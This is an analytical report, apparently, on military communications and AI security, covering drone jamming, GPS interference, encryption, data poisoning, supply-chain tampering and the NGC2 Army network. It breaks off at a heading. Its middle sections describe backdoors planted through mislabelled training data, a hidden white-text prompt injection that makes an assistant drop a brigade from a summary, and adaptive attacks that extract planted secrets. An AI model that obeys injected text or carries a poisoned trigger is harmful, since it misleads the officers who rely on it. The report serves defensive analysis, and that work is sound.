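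Ukrainian crews respond by moving the video to unusual frequencies. Some use bands above 7 GHz, and others convert the signal to the Ku band, where satellite traffic helps to hide it. Analogue repeaters extend the range but degrade the picture. Digital video is clearer and more resilient, but it costs more and has a longer delay. GIS Reports compares delays of 20 and 100 milliseconds. At 80 km/h, a drone travels about 0.4 metres during the shorter delay and 2.2 metres during the longer one, a difference that could determine whether it gets through a doorway. Digital video is therefore spreading mainly on long-range missions.

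Long-range drones can also connect through ordinary mobile phone networks. The workshop's engineers had flight controllers that plugged directly into a mobile modem, and relays that joined phone networks, Wi-Fi and cable into a single chain. GIS Reports cites Operation Spider's Web, the Ukrainian security service's strike deep inside Russia on 1 June 2025, as an example of what such links make possible. A jammer that blocks a phone network also cuts off the civilians and soldiers who use it. But when the network is on enemy territory, the enemy can switch it off.

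### Control through a fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone has no radio link to jam. It trails a thin glass thread from a spool, and pulses of light in the thread carry commands to the drone and video back to its crew. The thread gives off no radio signal that could reveal the drone or its crew. GIS Reports found in early 2026 that such drones were no longer a niche and made up a growing share of those that carry explosives into heavily jammed areas.

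Fibre also addresses the main worry about terminal guidance, because the pilot sees a clear picture and can turn the drone away until the moment of impact. A hill that would block a radio signal does not interrupt the link as long as the fibre is intact. In principle, the fibre could also carry enough video for a large recognition model to run on a computer beside the pilot, so the drone would not have to carry the chip.

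A drone that uses optical fibre instead of a radio link has to carry the fibre with it. Standard fibre a quarter of a millimetre thick weighs roughly 65 grams per kilometre, so 20 km weighs about 1.3 kg without the spool, which leaves less capacity for explosives and batteries. The drone can fly no further than the length of its fibre, and a sharp turn, a tree or a passing vehicle can break the fibre. If that happens, the drone is lost unless it also has a radio or terminal guidance. Fibre left lying across a field can also lead an enemy back towards the crew.

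Engineers on both sides have tried to use the spool's hollow core. Russian forces pack explosives into it, according to GIS Reports, while Ukrainian engineers are experimenting with putting electronics there. The Ukrainians said the windings around an explosive charge absorb some of its fragments, a loss Russia offsets by sending more drones.

A thread of this kind suits a drone that flies once, over a known distance. It cannot serve an aircraft that has to cross 1,000 km, and it cannot easily connect dozens of machines that need to share data. Such aircraft and machines still depend on radio, and many also depend on satellite navigation.

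### Why satellite navigation is easy to jam

A satellite of the American Global Positioning System (GPS) orbits about 20,000 km above the Earth and transmits a few tens of watts. Its antenna focuses this power downwards, making the signal on the ground as strong as if the satellite sent about 500 W equally in all directions. A receiver picks up about a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt, which is weaker than the receiver's own electrical noise.

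Receivers can use such a weak signal only because of spread spectrum. The civilian code runs at about a million steps a second and carries 50 bits of data a second, which gives a gain of about 20,000, or 43 dB. But a 10 W jammer with a clear view from 10 km away is about 80,000 times, or 49 dB, stronger than the satellite's signal, so it is still 6 dB stronger after the gain. At 20 km, the two would be about equal. A drone crew could respond to a jammed control link by sending up a relay to shorten the link, but it can't shorten the distance to a satellite.

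The receiver can, however, suppress signals from the direction of the jamming. A controlled reception pattern antenna does this with several small elements set a few centimetres apart. Jamming from one side reaches the nearest element first. In the simplest version, with two elements, a processor delays the nearer element's output until the two copies of the jamming line up, then subtracts one from the other to cancel the jamming. Signals from satellites elsewhere in the sky arrive with different delays, so much of their power survives the subtraction.

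If the antenna weakened the jamming a thousandfold, the 10 W jammer's reach would fall from 20 km to about 630 metres. Each extra element lets the processor cancel roughly one more jammer, so a seven-element antenna can cancel about six. An enemy can overload the antenna by placing more jammers in different directions, and it may lose any satellite that lies in nearly the same direction as a jammer. For GPS, the elements need to be about 10 cm apart, which makes a seven-element antenna about as wide as a dinner plate. GIS Reports adds that these antennas are expensive and need a lot of processing. They suit ships, aircraft and larger drones much better than disposable FPV drones.

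Encryption protects the receiver against spoofing. The civilian GPS code is public, so anyone with the right equipment can imitate the signal. Military codes are secret, and an enemy without the key cannot generate a false signal. The older military code also runs ten times as fast as the civilian one, which adds 10 dB of gain and would cut the example jammer's reach to about 6 km. Armed forces must keep the keys out of enemy hands, which is a reason not to put them in cheap drones that regularly crash behind enemy lines.

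Authentication is a lighter measure than encryption, and civilian receivers can use it too. Europe's Galileo satellites add a digital signature to their navigation data so a receiver can check where the data came from. Neither encryption nor authentication fully prevents an enemy from recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them a moment later, which may still shift the receiver's calculated position. A receiver also cannot decrypt or authenticate a signal that jamming has drowned out.

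Ukrainian forces assume that satellite navigation will fail near the front, and GIS Reports found that short-range FPV drones often fly without it because their pilots know the landscape. Larger drones combine several imperfect aids. Some use radio beacons at known ground locations, although errors typically reach tens of metres beyond 10 km. Others add correction data from base stations, which can make a satellite position accurate to centimetres but is no use without a satellite signal. A drone with a camera may also compare the ground with stored images.

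### Interference in Ukraine and the Gulf

Jamming has made expensive Western weapons less effective, as well as cheap drones. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, at first hit its targets about 70% of the time in Ukraine. Within six weeks, he said, Russian electronic warfare had cut that to 6%. Patt did not publish the firing records, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The Excalibur already used the encrypted military GPS signal, so the drop suggests that encryption helps little against jamming.

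The war with Iran has produced a second body of evidence, mostly from merchant ships. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury*, named after the American operation, reports that interference affected 1,100 vessels near the Strait of Hormuz between 28 February and 30 April 2026. Some lost their navigation signals and others received false positions. Iran used ground-based jammers, and according to the article, it is highly likely that some were Russian models. The article also cites another publication's figure of up to 80% disruption in the region to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, but this is a peak value and a poor guide to a typical day.

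The interference continued after the first phase of the war. In early August, the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British naval office that passes warnings to merchant ships, found that reports of interference were still below their March peak and that physical attacks were the greater concern. Ships had reported 16 projectile strikes in a month. On 24 September, an advisory from the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) said that interference was still recurring in the Gulf. Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) reported that by 17 November jamming was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day around the strait.

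These counts are hard to compare. JMIC recorded only about 30 passages a day through the strait in late September, so unless traffic had recovered enormously, the figure of 1,000 must include ships at anchor or elsewhere in the area. The number of reports also depends on how many ships are present and how many of them report. It is clearer that the interference persisted for nine months than whether it increased or decreased.

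Most merchant ships carry ordinary civilian equipment, so their experience does not show how a protected military receiver would have performed. The Dutch survey company Fugro provides limited evidence on protection. Its vessels need exact positions and sometimes had to stop work because of jamming. In MarineLink's *Fugro Arms Survey Fleet Against GPS Jamming After $28M Earnings Hit* (2026), Fugro's chief executive said that new antennas and filtering software on several vessels were already making a difference. He gave no measurements, but Fugro decided to extend the equipment to its other vessels in exposed areas.

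Protecting the signal does not protect the equipment at either end from physical attack. An article in The Space Review includes a satellite image of the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain after an Iranian attack destroyed large satellite communication terminals there. The article does not establish how far such strikes disrupted the wider American network.

### Encryption and forged commands

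Jamming a drone's radio link is easier than taking over the drone, because a jammer only has to prevent messages from arriving. To take over the drone, an enemy has to send a message that it will accept, and cryptography can make this practically impossible.

Encryption scrambles commands and video so that only someone with the key can read them. Authentication proves where a command came from. The pilot's radio uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from each command, and the drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If an enemy invents or alters a command, the tags do not match and the drone ignores it. A random guess at a 32-bit tag succeeds about once in 4 billion attempts. Each message also carries a running number, so the drone can reject a genuine command that an enemy has recorded and replayed.

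The protection uses some bandwidth. If a command takes 8 bytes, a 4-byte tag makes the message 50% longer. Sending the longer message in the same time over the same band reduces the spreading gain by almost 2 dB, so protection against forgery slightly weakens protection against jamming. Crews also have to distribute keys and give each drone its own, since otherwise an enemy who captured one drone could get the key to all the others.

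Authentication cannot stop jamming, because the drone has nothing to check if the command never arrives. Secret keys can still help indirectly, because a military radio may use one to generate its hopping order. An enemy who worked out the key could put the jammer's whole power on the right channel at every hop, which would remove the 20 dB gain from using 100 channels.

In December 2026, several announcements cast doubt on some of the cryptography now in use. On 2 December, the NSA (2026), the US intelligence agency that sets encryption standards for the country's most sensitive networks, urged their operators to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography at once. These methods use mathematics that should withstand quantum computers. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*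 (Otto, 2026) reports that the call came shortly before a 1 January deadline for the agency's new set of algorithms.

A day later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said there was no immediate threat and that exploiting the discovery would remain a matter for states, not criminals (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Britain kept its target of moving its highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

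On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so fixing the software that uses it would not remove them. The companies said that the US post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Their own move to the new standards had been several years away, but they now plan to make it in the first half of 2027.

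It is not yet clear which military links the discovery affects. Post-quantum standards mainly replace public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never shared a secret agree on a key or check a signature. If the weaknesses are in this kind of cryptography, a command network that connects thousands of users is probably more exposed than a drone whose crew loads a secret key by hand before take-off. The risk also depends on how long the information stays valuable. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later. Drone video will be worth little by then, but war plans and the names of informants may still be valuable.

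The new methods add more delay on a slow radio link. The digital signature in the NSA's new set of algorithms is 4,627 bytes long, compared with 96 bytes for an elliptic-curve signature in the old set. At 10,000 bits a second, it takes 3.7 seconds to send instead of less than a tenth of a second. That delay is tolerable when two radios first connect but not for every command, so commands will still need the short tags.

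The replacements are not fully trusted either. Earlier the same week, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of cryptography behind the new standards. Whitehouse said this attack was unrelated to the discovery and "not in the same ballpark". The NSA advises buyers to choose equipment with enough spare memory and processing power to change algorithms again. It also warns that some devices check their basic software with a method built into the hardware, and that if that method can't be updated, the owner has to replace the device. This matters less for an FPV drone that flies once than for a satellite terminal or an armoured vehicle's radio, which may stay in service for decades.

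## The case for securing software, data and models against cyberattack

Encryption protects a message while it travels between two computers, but not if the enemy already controls one of them. Advocates of secure software therefore want armed forces to concentrate on guarding code, data and models. They argue that an intruder can do more harm than a jammer, because the system keeps working but gives wrong answers.

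An intrusion can be harder to notice than jamming. A crew that loses its video notices at once and can try another channel. But if an intruder shifts a missile launcher's marked position on the shared map by 500 metres, the map still looks normal, and a staff may plan strikes from it for days. An intrusion can also affect more machines than a jammer, because a tampered update affects every machine that installs it, not only those within range. A tampered update from a large supplier of guidance modules, such as NORDA Dynamics, could affect thousands of drones.

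Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018) describes findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Testers using fairly simple tools took control of US weapon systems under development and worked largely undetected, while the officials in charge believed the systems were secure.

Intrusion is harder than jamming, however. A jammer needs power and a position within range, while an intruder needs a way into one particular system, which may take months to find and can be lost when somebody installs a patch. Much of the evidence on attacks against AI models comes from laboratories. In 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, still described the risks of data poisoning as theoretical, in a text reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective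 Robustness* (2025).

### Poisoned training data

The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) covers a model's life from design to disposal. One of the main threats it lists for the training stage is poisoning, in which an attacker may add false examples to the data, alter existing examples or their labels, or interfere with the learning procedure.

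Someone working for the enemy could put a backdoor in a model by mislabelling some of its training pictures. If missile launchers with an unusual painted mark are labelled as farm machinery, the model learns to recognise ordinary launchers but to classify marked ones as farm machinery. The enemy can then disguise a real launcher by painting the mark on it.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) contradicts this for language models. The experiments covered models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens (fragments of words). In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise the model to a similar degree.

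If a document averages 1,000 tokens, the largest training set held about 260 million documents, and roughly one in a million was poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model with a smaller set of new examples. Armed forces that adapt commercial or open models also use fine-tuning. But the largest model in the experiments was far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the experiments did not test a drone's recognition model.

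Since inspection finds so little, the main control is data provenance, a record of where each item came from and who has changed it since. Developers can use this record to exclude all data from a doubtful source. Small data sets also help, because a team with 5,000 pictures can look at all of them. But a provenance record can't show whether the enemy arranged the scene in front of a force's own camera.

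Language models that learn from the open web are harder to protect. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government by the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cites the Pravda network. Russia has used this mass of disinformation websites to influence what language models tell users about foreign affairs.

### Tampered components and false updates

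Most armed forces buy their chips, adapt a model that someone else built and often run it on a company's cloud computers. An attacker can tamper with any of these before delivery.

Attackers can quickly exploit a new source of components, as the civilian market for AI agents shows. Agents are language models that use other software and act without asking a person at each step. FDD reports that a security firm examined an online marketplace for agent add-ons and found 824 malicious ones among about 10,700, or about one in 13. The malicious add-ons looked harmless but gave their makers access to everything the agent could reach. A military programme would not normally install software from such a marketplace, but one of its suppliers might.

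The DoD wants its organisations to hold suppliers to their own security standards and to obtain a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. If a component has a flaw, the owner can use the list to find every system that contains it. FDD would extend the list to include a model's training data and the earlier models it was built from.

A digital signature protects software, such as a drone's AI model, on its way from the supplier to the machine. The supplier's computer reduces the update to a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The drone checks the signature with a matching public key before installing the update. The check shows who released the model and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the model is sound, because a model that someone poisoned during training gets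 a valid signature too. Signatures also rely on public-key cryptography, so the weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in December 2026 could make them less secure, depending on which algorithms those weaknesses affect.

If a team installs a bad update, it needs to be able to restore an earlier version. The DoD recommends containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, partly because they make this easy. Restoring an earlier version helps only after someone has noticed the fault.

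A supplier can also cause problems without any tampering, by changing or withdrawing a model. Maathuis and Cools (2025) argue in *Digital Sovereignty Control Framework for Military AI-based Cyber Security* that armed forces must therefore keep control of their data, supply contracts and models. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic was an example of this kind of supplier problem.

### Stolen accounts

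An attacker who steals a password does not need a flaw in the software, because the network treats the thief as a legitimate user. Least-privilege access limits the damage by giving each person and program only the access their work requires. A thief with a fuel clerk's account could read or falsify fuel records but could not open the target list.

Activity logs record who opened or changed what. They can expose an intruder, for instance when a clerk's account starts copying maps at three in the morning. They matter as much for recovery. If the logs show that a stolen account altered 40 records, the staff can correct those 40 instead of having to distrust the whole database.

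Isolation divides a network into parts, so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. All three controls need constant monitoring, and the DoD warns that an enemy may send a system large numbers of meaningless inputs or queries to make it more expensive to monitor.

### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Access rules work less well when the user is a language model that reads documents. Suppose an analyst uploads a captured enemy report and asks an AI assistant for a summary. The report contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, to leave out one of the brigades. If the assistant follows it, the summary reads well but omits the brigade, even though nobody has stolen a password or broken into a network.

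Programmers solved a similar problem with databases. Attackers would type a command into a box meant for a name, and the database would carry it out. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never treats a name as a command. A language model, however, receives its instructions and the document as a single sequence of tokens, and works out its response from all of them together. Training can make a model more likely to ignore orders in a document, but the right wording may still overcome that training.

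Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that prompt injection may be impossible to eliminate, according to FDD. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's similar view that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

The same paper cites Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, in programming tasks. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would be 38% and 99%. The lower actual rates suggest that some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Even so, an enemy with a hundred attempts would probably succeed.

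Defences often look better than they are because their developers test them on a fixed list of known attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies in which the attackers adapted to the defence. One group beat each of eight published defences against prompt injection more than half the time. The other succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve defences meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules.

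*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a language model tried to extract planted secrets, revising its approach after each failure. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary code to check the model's answers before the user saw them, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result is encouraging for protecting secrets, because programmers can specify what the code should look for. It would be far harder to write code that detects an omission, such as a brigade missing from the model's answer.

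A real enemy would be at some disadvantage, because someone who plants a document usually can't see how the assistant responds and adapt. But the enemy can practise on a commercial model, and Maven's language tools have been built on commercial models. There's little sign that newer models have removed the problem. In November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by a team that includes Google DeepMind researchers, called prompt injection "quite far from solved", although models now score nearly perfectly on some standard tests.

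Designers can still limit what a deceived model can do. According to FDD, most AI agent failures happen because somebody gave the agent authority it should never have had. FDD recommends a method from Idaho National Laboratory that starts from the outcomes an organisation cannot accept and works back to remove every path to them. In a command network, this might mean that no assistant can change a target's coordinates or send a strike order, whatever text it has read. The assistant could still write a false summary, because writing summaries is its job, so an officer would have to look at the original report before an important decision.

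### When the enemy captures a model

If a drone crashes without exploding, the enemy gets its computer and perhaps its model. With the model, engineers can test camouflage and decoys against it thousands of times in a workshop, without the risk of trying them in battle. The model is easier to extract if the computer is unencrypted, like the one in Russia's Molniya drone.

Encrypting the stored model helps, but the drone needs the key to run it. The crew can load the key just before launch, into memory that loses its contents when the power fails. A crash that breaks the battery connection then leaves only the encrypted copy. A drone that comes down intact is harder to protect, because its working memory holds the model in readable form while the computer is running. Tamper-resistant chips can help, but their price is easier to justify for a large reconnaissance aircraft than for a drone that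 flies once.

An enemy can also copy a model without capturing any equipment, by sending it many inputs and training a substitute on the answers. This threat, which is on the DoD's list, is greater for a server with thousands of users than for a drone. Query limits slow the attacker down, and logs may reveal the unusual pattern of queries.

Frequent retraining makes a stolen model less useful, though the retrained model may share some of the stolen one's weaknesses. The DoD wants forces to destroy a model's parameters, data and test results when they retire a system. On a cloud service, the owner does this by destroying the encryption keys.

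### What the Pentagon asks engineers to do

Most of these controls are ordinary cybersecurity measures. The DoD takes its recommended controls from the general catalogue for US national security systems and marks which apply to the model and which to the computers that host it. But AI adds work at every stage, and one threat still has no adequate remedy.

| Threat | Standard control | What AI adds |
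|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Restricted access to training computers | A record of the origin of all training data |
| Tampered component | Supplier checks and a bill of materials | The same checks for data and earlier models |
| False or faulty update | Signatures and a way back to the old version | New accuracy tests after retraining |
| Stolen account | Least privilege, logs and isolation | Limits on what an AI agent may do |
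| Prompt injection | Checks on output by ordinary code | No complete fix |
| Stolen model | Encryption and secure disposal | Query limits and regular retraining |

Under the DoD's process, an official has to authorise the computers and network that host a model before anyone uses them. The model doesn't need its own authorisation, but its developers have to supply evidence of its origin and training, along with the results of security scans and tests. The DoD wants some of these tests run in conditions that resemble contested operations. Teams should scan the system again whenever they add a model.

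They also have to decide in advance what would make them retrain a model and when it should stop learning. A model that keeps learning in the field can adapt to new conditions, but the enemy can also keep poisoning it.

The guide lets organisations choose which controls suit their system, and it doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation. Officials can authorise a system with known flaws if they document the risk and a plan to deal with it. The DoD also concedes that it can't say in general how much evidence is enough. The authorising official isn't responsible for the model's performance, although test results should inform the decision. This division of duties is awkward for AI, because the only visible sign of poisoning may be that the model performs badly.

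AI agents also make the standard controls harder to apply. FDD notes that the usual logging rules assume an organisation can trace each action to a particular user, which becomes very difficult when agents create other agents. In May 2026, Executive Gov reported that the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand had issued joint guidance on securing agents.

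### The warning about the NGC2 prototype

The US Army's new command network, NGC2, is the best-documented case of a system lacking these controls. In 2025 Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Eight weeks later, it announced that a version was working in a field test. On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a highly critical internal memo.

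Stone (2025) reports in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo* that Chiulli found any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and no log recorded what users did. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. The platform also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 possible flaws that still needed examining. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk" because an enemy might gain lasting access that nobody could detect.

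In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes a passage in which Chiulli described an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

The missing logs were arguably worse than the flaws in the code. Automatic scans often list flaws that no attacker could use, so the totals are a poor measure of how easy the system was to break into. But without logs, the Army had no reliable way to find out whether anyone had already misused it.

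Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said it had dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, told Stone he thought only one application still had flaws and said the Army had fixed many problems within days or weeks. His written statement, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' U.S. army memo*, described the memo as part of a process for "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities". The next field exercise went ahead on 15 September without delay, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*.

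In these replies, no one disputed what Chiulli found. Palantir answered only for its own product, whereas the memo covered the whole platform and the applications on it. The claim of quick repairs is plausible for access rules and logs, which engineers can often add within days. A proper review of more than 600 possible flaws would probably take longer than the ten days between the memo and the exercise.

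Later evidence is more favourable, though incomplete. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks, assessed NGC2 alongside its field tests over the following year. But GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) shows that the Army's evaluation of an exercise in early 2026 put off reviewing the system's vulnerabilities until future events.

By the desert exercise of July 2026, the network included more than 40 applications from over 60 companies, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Officials said that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. They also said that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the memo.

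During recent testing, monitoring software noticed unusual behaviour in one application and quarantined it automatically. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division told Axios that the application stayed isolated while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Axios does not report what they found, so the incident may have been a false alarm. Even so, this monitoring is a clear change from the prototype, on which the Army could not see what users were doing. However, an enemy who learns what triggers the automatic quarantine could try to use it to shut down a healthy application during a battle.

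The exercise also showed how security can hinder soldiers. An earlier version of the tablet software made them enter long passwords repeatedly, while wearing combat gloves and riding in moving vehicles. After commanders complained, the companies changed it so that soldiers log in once and other checks run in the background. This is far more practical, but it relies on those checks to stop an enemy who picks up a tablet that is still logged in.

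Any remaining weakness will matter more as the network spreads. DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026) reports that the October contract begins with I Corps, whose units may be thousands of miles apart in the Pacific. It also reports that III Armored Corps in Texas had begun receiving the basic layers in September. According to GAO, the Army tentatively aims to reach 11 divisions and four corps by the end of September 2032.

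### The shortage of skilled defenders

All this work needs people who understand both AI and security. The DoD names seven groups that help protect a model, from data engineers and cybersecurity teams to lawyers and ordinary users. A headquarters may be able to call on all of them, but a ship at sea has to manage with its crew and can't get help from shore if jamming cuts its satellite link.

Demchak (2026), in *Cyberattack-Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Navies*, argues that the key to defending AI is having the right people in place, as it always has been in cybersecurity. Navies have too few of these people, so Demchak proposes a scoring rubric to help commands work out which skills a mission needs and where to post the people who have them. Using such a rubric, a command might post specialists to a ship whose air defence depends on an AI model rather than to one that uses AI only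 to order spare parts. Even with too few specialists, a navy that posts them carefully can avoid leaving its most exposed systems without any.

In CyberScoop's *Navy's Anne Marie Schumann on matching cyber talent to mission needs*, the US Navy's principal cyber adviser also describes a growing gap in the cyber workforce. Schumann wants ships and shore bases to share one security system, so that sailors don't have to learn two sets of tools, and wants AI to take over repetitive tasks. CIMSEC's *Leading the Digital Fight* recommends that the Navy record digital skills wherever they occur, so that commanders can find, for example, a pilot who also writes code.

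These proposals rest more on professional judgement than on measurements of how well different crews withstand an attack. The NGC2 case gives them some support. The prototype lacked access rules and logs, which were familiar controls, but it took an official who knew what to look for to notice.

### How AI changes the speed of attack and defence

AI lets attackers make far more attempts. The automated attacker in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* got Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 to reveal all their planted secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but revealed the same secrets. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found that stronger models also write more complex attacks. A better model may therefore resist older attacks but also help an enemy write new ones. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in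 December 2026 suggest that AI can also find flaws in methods that human experts had trusted.

The US Army is preparing for attacks of this kind. Its *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes an event in April at which 14 technology executives discussed an imaginary crisis in the Pacific. In the scenario, an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously, changing its methods faster than human defenders could respond. That speed was an assumption of the exercise, not a finding, and several of the companies present sell the kind of tool the Army was asking about. The Army plans to try out promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

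Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, distinguished between human speed, machine speed and organisational speed. Organisational speed may be the hardest to improve. An attacker can use a new model on the day it appears, but a defender has to test a patch, get it approved and deliver it to units that may be out of contact. This is why NGC2 is scanned continuously. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested the network, told Axios it would "take forever" to build the whole system and then take it apart for security checks.

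Automatic quarantine can isolate an application in seconds, without waiting for approval. People still need time to investigate, and soldiers cannot use the application until the investigation ends.

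## The case for backup channels and dispersed command

When monitoring software quarantines an application, soldiers must do its work another way until the investigation ends. Advocates of backup command arrangements want armed forces to plan for such losses everywhere. They assume that an enemy will destroy, jam or corrupt parts of any network whatever its owners do, so command has to keep working when any one part is lost. Losey (2023), in *Military must train to fight when communications break down*, quotes Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who takes it as given that "in places, our communications are going to break and fail".

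### Baran's network without a centre

The engineer Paul Baran worked on this problem for the US Air Force in the early 1960s, when planners feared a nuclear attack. His *On Distributed Communications* (1964) examines how several hundred stations could still communicate after an attack had destroyed many of them. In a star network, every message passes through a central station, so an enemy can cut off all communication by destroying that one station. In a mesh, each station connects to several neighbours, so messages can travel around the damage.

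Baran measured survival as the share of all stations that escaped destruction and could still reach the largest group of survivors. The model network had 324 stations in a square grid, which takes at least 323 links to connect. With about three times as many links, roughly 970, the network could withstand very heavy attacks and lose almost no stations beyond those destroyed. Adding more links helped little. However, the network broke up quickly once damage passed a certain level, so a planner has to judge in advance how bad the attack will be.

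Baran also tested a cheaper scheme that gave each pair of stations three separate routes, fixed beforehand, and it did much worse. If each route passes through five stations and an attack destroys 40% of all stations, a given route has a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance of surviving, and the chance that at least one of the three survives is only about 22%. In a mesh, messages can be rerouted after the attack through whatever stations and links remain. But extra links help this much only if they fail more or less independently. *On Distributed Communications Networks* (Baran, 1962) had already set out this condition.

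### One brigade's PACE plan

Armies have usually relied on something closer to fixed routes in the form of a PACE plan, an ordered list of four ways to communicate: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. Breaking Defense's *Picking up the PACE* (2026) gives a typical list, which runs from secure FM radio through satellite calls and long-range HF radio to an infrared strobe light or a runner.

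Suppose a brigade hunting a missile launcher shares a digital map with its division. If the map fails, the brigade plans to switch to text chat, then voice radio, then couriers. While the map works, the division's software can label vehicles in the brigade's drone video and rank the available weapons, using fuel and ammunition figures directly from sensors on friendly vehicles.

When jamming cuts the main link, the brigade switches to text over a satellite. A 200-character message takes about 1,600 bits, while one second of digital video may take 5 million bits, so the division's recognition models no longer receive images. A language model can still summarise the messages, but the ranking software can use only figures that somebody types in. The Modern War Institute's *PACE Communications Card* (2025), a sample plan for a division and its brigades, limits this step to satellite bursts of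 30 to 60 seconds and allows no free text, which would leave a language model very little to work with.

If the satellite fails too, operators read reports aloud over the radio, and the AI tools receive nothing until a clerk enters what the operator heard. An eight-digit grid reference fixes a position to within 10 metres, but an error of one in the first digit moves the point by 10 km, so the card tells operators to read coordinates back. People can still give orders by voice, and the U.S. Army's *Beyond SATCOM* calls radios the most reliable way to maintain command in degraded conditions. At the last step, couriers carry one-line orders and printed coordinates, with a stamp or signature to prove they are genuine. By then, the division's software may be using data that is hours old.

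The card also sets out when to move down the list. Stations check in every 15 minutes and shift to the alternate channel after two missed checks in a row. If a link fails just after a check, half an hour may pass before the second miss, and a launcher driving at 40 km/h covers 20 km in that time. A faster trigger is the loss of more than half the data for 10 minutes. Partial jamming may not set off either trigger, and soldiers mistook it for faulty equipment during an exercise called Ivy Mass.

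A communications plan that lists four methods can still depend on a single network. In early 2024, III Armored Corps set up its headquarters in the Mojave Desert to command a division in an exercise. One network component failed, and the corps had no voice, data or backup link to the division for four days, according to *PACE on Paper, Silence on the Gun Line* by Bradley and Almanza, two of the corps's officers. They write that units often treat the plan as a formality and run all four methods over the same network. A plan may also list a radio that the subordinate divisions have not yet received.

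Lieutenant General Matthew McFarlane, who commands I Corps, declared traditional PACE plans "dead" in August 2026. An enemy who jams several frequency bands at once can block the first three methods before a soldier finishes switching between them. McFarlane wants a mesh that splits and encrypts each message and sends the pieces simultaneously over several kinds of link, including tactical radios, commercial networks and low-orbit satellites.

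This is much nearer to Baran's design, and the criticism of step-by-step switching seems right. But the plan's last line, a runner, is still useful because a runner can carry messages when jamming covers every band a mesh of radios uses. Other parts of the Army still expect units to use the plans. In the same month, Feeney (2026) wrote in *Emulating the invisible threat*, an account from an Army research centre, that units must work through the PACE plan when communications fail.

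### Automatic rerouting and local copies

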